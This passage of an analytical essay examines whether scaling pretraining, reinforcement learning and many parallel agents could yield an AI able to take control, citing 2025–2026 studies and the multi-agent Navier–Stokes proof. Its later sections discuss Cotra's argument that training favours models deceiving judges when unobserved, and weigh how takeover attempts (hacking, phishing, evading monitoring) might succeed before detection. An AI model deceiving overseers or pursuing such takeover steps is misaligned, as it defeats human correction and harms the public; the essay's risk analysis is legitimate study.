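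Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to distrust that sum. An earlier estimate held that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they looked for the inventions behind that gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the changes' separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the researchers could explain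 a factor of less than 100.

The rest appeared when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the compute used for a notable model in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times, and for a notable model in 2023 the switch to transformers increases efficiency by a factor of about 352. The gain from Hoffmann's rebalancing of model size and training text also grows with scale. It makes little difference to small models but increases efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level of compute. The full reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

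Innovations of this kind are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. We therefore cannot fully determine how much progress came from scale and how much from method. Every GPT model used the transformer, which dates from 2017. As OpenAI's training runs grew, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew too, without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency rises by 63% a year across a series of growing transformers if the baseline is an LSTM, but does not rise if the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

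The LSTM curve is the weak point of the study. The largest models had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two curves by a quarter, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

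They also left out training data, which may have mattered more than design in recent years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combined public model recipes with public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and used the combinations to train small models, which were scored on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it went into making large runs possible. Very large networks tend to break during training because the signals that adjust their weights grow far too large or fade away. A fix for this may save no compute in a small experiment but still determine whether a large run works.

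Beren similarly argues that enlarging a network, an obvious thing to try, failed for decades because researchers lacked at least one of five things: a training goal with no shortcuts, rich enough data, a stable design, a good algorithm for adjusting the weights, or hardware and software that could handle larger networks. Performance began to improve smoothly with scale once they had all five. Within the GPT series, then, scale produced most of the improvement, but only because other people had already solved these problems.

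Both sides of the dispute about missing ingredients can use this as evidence. A sceptic can say that the next obstacle will need another invention like the transformer, and a believer can answer that the invention may already exist but look unimpressive because nobody has tried it at sufficient scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. Finding such methods would take a great deal of compute, which also affects how quickly AI systems could improve themselves by research alone.

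### Larger runs return in 2026

Pretraining began growing again, as Epoch AI had predicted it would once post-training became expensive too. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes as the company's first completely new base model since GPT-4.5, more than a year earlier. Anthropic released its Mythos model the same spring. Neither company published its compute, but outsiders can estimate it from the electricity supply. One estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts from 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-4's total. Only months earlier, You had told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP was unlikely before 2027.

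Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos made about six months' progress in two on Anthropic's own index of test results, but outside estimates placed it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's broader index. Todd thinks the jump on Anthropic's index was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes, however, that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what the long-run growth of training compute would predict anyway. If so, Mythos is evidence that extra pretraining compute still improves models at the usual rate, but not that the rate has increased.

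GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Lü (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that it was OpenAI's largest training project yet, with pretraining on more than 100,000 chips at a data centre in Texas. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so pretraining can't take all the credit for the result. But the 2025 claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worthwhile looks wrong, because the companies best placed to judge the returns went back to paying for them.

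### Data, power and money

Equal scaling means that each hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls data the fossil fuel of AI and says "we have but one internet". *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026 still had enough text. It also estimates that the best use of the available compute would require about 4.5 times more text than exists by 2028, and about 15 times more by 2031.

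Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, which Nesov thinks works for four or five passes. They can also have models write new text. MacKenzie reports a warning about this from Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language models for Maltese. Much of the Maltese online is poor machine translation, and a model trained on all of it performs worse than one trained on a careful selection. The problem may be milder for generated mathematics and code, which companies can check automatically. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages will slow AI progress without stopping it.

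Chips and electricity are easier to forecast, because data centres take years to build. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) counts those runs per month and expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that site would be enough for a run of more than 10²⁸ FLOP, so the hardware for another tenfold increase is on its way. MacKenzie describes a gas plant being built in Pennsylvania, largely to power data centres, that will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Scotland uses at its winter peak. Companies have also trained models for longer, which according to Epoch AI accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That can't continue indefinitely, because a model that took years to train would be outdated by the time it was finished.

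Money may run short first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, which MacKenzie points out means diminishing returns. If GPT-4.5's pretraining cost around $200 million, as in Epoch's illustration, a hundredfold increase in scale would cost $20 billion at the same prices, and a second would cost $2 trillion. Falling chip prices lower these costs, but not by factors of a hundred. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the global supply at the end of 2025, so leading companies can keep growing faster than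 the chip industry, but only for a few years. Investors may lose patience before then if each new model is only a little better than the last.

Nesov's forecast accounts for most of these limits. In it, the largest runs grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. That is about a 170-fold increase in five years, a little more than one full GPT step, and part of the added compute would be wasted because there isn't enough text to train on. Larger pretraining runs alone would have to produce a model able to take control within about one more step of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, or such a model would not emerge until the 2030s.

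## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning and longer thinking

That forecast covers only pretraining, but since late 2024 developers have had another way to use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, the best models then gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. How developers added an ability that earlier language models lacked, and how much compute it takes to extend it, is relevant to whether other gaps will close in the same way.

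### Training on problems a program can check

Reasoning models learn from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. A pretrained model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become a little more likely and those in failed attempts a little less likely.

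GRPO, the method used to train the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, counts an attempt as good only if its reward is above the average for its group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so the training signal is +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one, before rescaling. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

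The model can learn to reason without being shown how. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that answers at once does very little computation first. Writing out steps gives it more computation and lets it use its own intermediate results. Attempts that split up a problem, check a result or go back after a mistake reach the right answer more often, so training makes these habits more common, and the attempts get longer. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, notes in a forum discussion, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), that R1's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 rounds of training, although DeepSeek had not tried to influence their length.

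Reinforcement learning works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a success about four times in five. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 will. Even a success provides little information, because the model gets a single grade for a chain of thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

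### Where the gains came from

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making them longer, and the developer pays for this only once, in training. It also teaches the model to use much longer chains of thought, which cost money every time someone runs the model. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumes was its base.

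Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points fell close to a straight line. The earlier model's score was slightly below the line. That vertical gap is the gain from training when both models write the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
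|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition practice) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's answers, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. Two Epoch AI researchers had previously tested Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking switched off and credited about half the gain to training. They acknowledged that even then it wrote about twice as much as the earlier model, so some of the half they credited to training came from longer answers.

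Ord's figures come from one pair of models at one company, and they don't separate the causes of the improvement. The earlier Sonnet probably could not have gained 45 points just by writing more, because it had not been trained to use the extra space. The split does show how much of the improvement users must pay for again with every answer.

### The price of the next step

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted the scores against thinking time and the other against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord compared their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would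 take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord then converted the result into GPT steps, each a hundredfold increase in training compute. Two older estimates suggest that one step is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time does, matching one GPT step takes about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

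Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had already increased reinforcement learning by about that much, at most doubling the cost of training a model. They could do this because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds only 10%. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were about equal for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each later one by nearly ten. A further millionfold increase would require five data centres the size of xAI's for every chip xAI had used, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that longer thinking was the main kind of scaling left, and that it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

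Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much a pair of charts can prove. They have few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing such methods and fitted the scores to an S-shaped curve:

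R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Some choices of method raised the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast a run approached it. This supports Ord's critics, because a slope measured on o1 may not hold for a later method. The curve also counts against them, because for any given model, method and set of tasks, more compute will not raise the success rate above the ceiling.

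In the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a commenter named Jacob found a gap in Ord's explanation. If reinforcement learning needed a constant 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, a graph of scores against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. For the slope to be flatter, something must get worse as training goes on. Jacob suggested a few possible causes, including the growing length of the attempts. Ord calculated that if length rises in proportion to the number of rounds, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds. That would halve the slope. Jacob agreed, but expected the overall effect to be milder, partly because developers can improve the problems they use for training. His guess works out at 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute for one GPT step, instead of a million.

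Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, and that GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it ran. Ord accepted that training lets models gain from more thinking, but replied that this thinking still makes every answer more expensive.

Longer thinking may not stay this expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at a third of the cost. Costs can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If both double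 when the task doubles in length, the model isn't approaching the point where hiring a person is cheaper. Redwood illustrates this with invented data, and only suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with progress slowing appreciably from 2027. He also suspected that companies would return to pretraining for its remaining gains, which they did within months.

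### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid rewarding a curve for fitting the past, the researchers fitted each one to early data and scored its predictions for the next six months. They then added a data point and repeated the test.

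Epoch AI's general index, a mathematics index, and the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best overall fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

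The exception was WeirdML V2, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best, indicating no speed-up. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that explains the result, the speed-up on the other measures depended on what developers trained models to do. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up. The other measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

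The timing also doesn't fit neatly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier estimate, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer on AI nostalgebraist separated the general index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later, though many people credited it to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research.

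### A new idea, or a new outlet for compute

By one account, progress from scaling stalled until a new idea revived it. With GPT-4.5, larger pretraining runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains, while the new kind of training begun with o1 a few months earlier was bringing rapid progress. Transformer quotes Sutskever as calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, after which "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

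But reinforcement learning was not new. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its main algorithms in the 1980s, and DeepMind used reinforcement learning in 2017 to train AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Developers had lacked a language model good enough to solve hard problems occasionally, so that there were successes to reward. Large-scale pretraining produced such a model, which on this account is why the old method now worked. Most of what a reasoning model knows still comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning refines how the model reasons with that knowledge. Developers then improved the results by scaling up again, this time using more compute for reinforcement learning and for thinking.

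The second account fits the evidence better, though it makes the change sound too automatic. Khatri and colleagues' ceilings show that the choice of method matters, and if nostalgebraist is right, one of the best-funded AI companies took about a year longer than its rival to get the full benefit. The return to larger pretraining runs in 2026 also suggests that gains from pretraining had slowed but not stopped.

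As of 2023, predicting text had not taught models to reason carefully. The gap then narrowed quickly, with only a small addition to the cost of training. This is evidence against the view that each missing ingredient will take decades, but the example covers only work that a program can check. It also counts against the strictest form of the direct route, in which pretraining alone is enough.

### Searching for a program that could take over

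One of the weakest points of the direct route is that the web has little text from which a model could learn strategy. Reinforcement learning reduces this weakness because a model that learns from rewards does not need such text. Some people who work on AI safety therefore argue that enough reinforcement learning on something like a transformer would find programs able to plan and carry out a takeover.

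The argument treats training as a search through programs. A network's weights amount to a program, and each adjustment to them produces a slightly different one. Pretraining favours programs that predict text well, while reinforcement learning favours programs that complete tasks, whatever methods they use. On long and difficult tasks, programs that set subgoals, anticipate opponents and recover from setbacks should do better, so a large enough search should find them. Neither people nor the resulting model would need to invent a new design.

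Ajeya Cotra made the classic version of this case in July 2022, before ChatGPT, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that pretrains a large network and then trains it on a wide range of computer tasks, with rewards based partly on people's judgements. The argument assumes that the same basic method, with bigger networks and harder tasks, eventually produces a model that can do scientific research on its own.

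Cotra's argument is mostly about motive. Human judges make mistakes, so a model that understands its situation can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, for example by hiding a failed experiment. Training then favours models that deceive only when they don't expect to be caught. Once many copies of such a model are doing research that people can't follow, people lose the power to correct them, and the copies may serve their goals better by seizing control than by obeying.

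Cotra thus assumes the disputed ability. Training on short, checkable tasks need not produce long-range strategy. A mathematics problem ends within hours and has a definite answer, whereas a takeover might take months or years against people who adapt. Developers can't let a model attempt thousands of real takeovers to learn which plans work. They could simulate them, but the model would then learn what works in the simulation, which might not work in reality. Longer tasks also make training more expensive, because an attempt that uses a thousand times as many tokens costs at least a thousand times as much and may still produce only one grade to learn from.

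Much therefore depends on whether skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, and there is some evidence that they do. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved with more thinking only up to the lengths used in training. An early model trained almost entirely on chains of at most 100,000 tokens would gain nothing from thinking for a million, but some recent models keep improving well past their training length. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Such improvement is probably easiest to achieve where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. Hacking is one of the six abilities Baum lists for a takeover. Progress in persuading officials or outmanoeuvring a government is much harder to recognise, so a model could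 spend a long time refining a bad plan.

The compute required is a further obstacle. Nesov's forecast has the largest pretraining runs growing about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031. If reinforcement learning grew at the same rate, it would fall short of one GPT step even on Jacob's more generous estimate, which calls for at least a thousandfold increase. A training method with twice the slope would cut Ord's millionfold requirement to a thousandfold and Jacob's thousandfold to about 32-fold. The reinforcement-learning form of the direct route is therefore most plausible if training methods keep improving, which means it depends on more than scale.

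## The Navier–Stokes proof: what thousands of copies add

Anyone with a trained model and enough chips can run more copies of it, without waiting for someone to discover a better training method. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. If running more copies is enough to improve a model's performance that much, many copies of a model might be able to take control of the world even if one copy could not.

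### What the agents proved, and who helped

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner strand as it speeds up. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

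The official problem has four versions, and settling any one counts as a solution. In versions A and B the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D. Both allow an outside force, so the proof leaves open whether a flow without one can also break down.

The work began on September 1 with an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Staff assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and to some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

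One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in these equations. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this help. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

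The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. With 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compares the total to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

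These figures don't show how much the copies contributed. The model was new, OpenAI switched to a further-trained version partway through, and people decided where to send the agents and what to tell them. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the result with what a smaller team or a weaker model achieved.

### The dispute over private data

OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later realised that the rumour was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours after Buckmaster's announcement. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged that word of the pair's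 method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used their model to finish the work. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to the same article.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It adds that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no outside force. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the episode raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

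If the data did help, the agents deserve less of the credit for the ideas. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that famous problems were now within reach and worth a large effort. The dispute matters less to the wider question of what AI can do in mathematics, because AI had produced hundreds of other important results by November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

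### Why copies help when a program can check the answer

If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 99.995%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to about 1%, and reaching 99% would take 4.6 million attempts. Running many copies can make a rare success nearly certain, but only if the model is already fairly close to solving the problem. When success is this rare, making each attempt a thousand times more likely to succeed helps as much as running a thousand times as many copies.

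The formula assumes that someone can recognise a success. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about ten of the 10,000 proofs would be right, but finding them by hand would require reading thousands of long, plausible, wrong ones. Lean can check the proofs automatically.

OpenAI's agents shared results, which can be far more efficient than making independent attempts. Suppose a proof has five steps and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. An agent that tries the whole proof in one go will succeed about once in 100,000 tries. If agents can check each step and share it, they need about ten tries per step, or about 50 short tries in all. This assumes they know which steps lead to the goal. OpenAI's staff helped with that by choosing the Euler equations as an easier problem and passing the solution on to the agents.

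Anthropic also tested teamwork on finding security flaws in software, another task with checkable answers. Agents that could coordinate focused on the most promising places, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, while independent agents searched only the areas the researchers had given them. In this task, though, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. Anthropic says coordination is much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects.

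### Where more copies stop helping

When no program can check the answers, developers can have the copies vote and use the most common answer. Course slides from Stanford (2026) give the example of Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics. Voting raised its score on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain levelled off before 100 samples per question. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, adding votes makes the mistake more likely to win.

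Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, averaged over many problems. If it has that chance on every problem, 10,000 copies would solve nearly all of them. But it might instead succeed once in a hundred attempts on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. Then even a million copies would solve only that tenth. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* found that teams combining different models outperformed teams of identical agents, as one would expect if blind spots matter. Asking identical agents to try different approaches, as OpenAI did, may help too, but it can't produce an idea that the model never has.

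Some work also has to happen in order. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where agents can start a step only after the steps it depends on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a task has 1,000 equal steps and the longest chain has 100, a million agents can finish at most ten times as fast as one.

### Naam, Brown and the value of 10,000 agents

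Naam, who thinks extra agents mostly add speed, argued a month after the proof that the gains from adding them often shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. Naam plotted the gains measured in experiments with parallel agents against the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. The measured gains were already far lower at 100 agents, and the gap grew to orders of magnitude when Naam extended the curves to a billion agents. Naam also cites figures from OpenAI's research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. These figures are weaker evidence, because experiments also need chips, and a chip shortage would limit them however well the agents worked. Naam acknowledges that experimental data is limited and that the returns may change.

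Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and now works on its multi-agent systems, also accepts that splitting work among agents is less efficient than using one, because no agent has all the context. But he told Patel that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it makes sense to divide very long thinking among many agents, which he considers very effective if done well. He added that there isn't very good science on teams as large as the one that solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI already sells a small version of this in the "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6, which, according to the company's description quoted in Latent Space, runs four agents by default and uses more tokens to get stronger results sooner.

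Toby Ord has estimated this loss, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*. He found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well, but could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Going from one agent to 10,000 means multiplying by ten four times, so the whole team is equivalent to one agent doing 81 to 625 times as much thinking (3⁴ to 5⁴). If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match them.

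By the estimates Ord used for reasoning models, a thousandfold increase in thinking time is worth about one GPT step. Very roughly, then, 10,000 copies add a little less than one GPT step. This extrapolates far beyond the small teams in which the pattern was seen, and it assumes that a single agent could keep making progress for years. But it suggests that a large team can do what the next generation of models might do alone, and that adding copies won't make up for a model being several generations short of able to take control.

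Better teamwork could raise that figure. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts to organise them. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would have to design how agent teams are organised, much as they design companies, but that he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work too. Ord had hoped that the returns to extra agents would be lower, since that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. The returns matter because, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, if automated research rapidly multiplies the number of AI researchers, progress depends much more on how well they can divide the work.

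### Ord and Patel on the rest of mathematics

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even if proof were completely automated, the deepest parts of mathematics would be left to people. Someone would still have to choose what to prove. More statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved one every microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without going through the bad ones. Ord saw very little evidence on whether AI can do this, and noted that developers have no good test for it and so no clear reward to train on.

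Ord ranks opening new fields even higher. Nineteenth-century mathematicians extended geometry to curved spaces and to more than three dimensions. Someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Patel agrees that AI has advanced most where answers are easy to verify, such as in finding counterexamples. But Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. The Navier–Stokes work supports both of them. People had written the problem down precisely in 2000, and OpenAI's staff picked the Euler problem that led to the solution. Still, those contributions were small compared with the proof, which mathematicians had failed to find for decades. An AI system with narrow abilities can achieve a great deal if it has well-chosen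 goals, wherever they come from. Patel expects this to matter even more in AI research, where a method that works is valuable whether or not it deepens anyone's understanding.

### Which parts of taking control can be checked

Some parts of gaining control resemble the search for a proof, because success is easy to recognise. An agent can tell whether a break-in gave it access to a computer, or whether stolen money arrived. If it tries to trick 10,000 people into giving up a password, it needs to fool only one. The targets mostly decide separately, so the formula for repeated attempts applies fairly well.

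Winning over a particular government or predicting how a nuclear power would respond to a blackout is different from proving a theorem. TechSpot notes that OpenAI's approach is harder to apply where correctness is less clear-cut. No program can check a plan for taking over the world, and 10,000 copies voting on one may all misjudge people in the same way. Technology research falls in between. Clark quotes DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and real-world testing to limit AI scientists more than a lack of promising ideas will, so a team that designs a thousand new weapons would still have to build and test them.

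The number of copies could also matter, as it does in Christiano's takeover scenario, where AI systems already do much of the world's work. A million copies doing separate jobs don't lose efficiency the way a team working on a single problem does.

Failure is also riskier in a takeover than in mathematics, because a failed attack can alert people who then shut down every copy, while a failed proof only wastes some tokens. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposing the operation. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is then at most 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however many attempts the system makes. To improve those odds, the copies would have to make each attempt more likely to succeed or harder to detect, and a team that needs millions of messages to coordinate leaves a lot of evidence for anyone monitoring it.

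## Anthropic's automated research: can scaled models find what is missing?

A model several generations away from being able to take control could still help build one that can. Scaling has to achieve less for this indirect route to work than for the direct one. The model can be slow, expensive and clumsy at most jobs, as long as it is good enough at AI research to produce a better successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks its growing use of AI in research points toward RSI, "given enough compute", but adds that nobody has achieved it yet and that it isn't inevitable.

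### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far Anthropic has got is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

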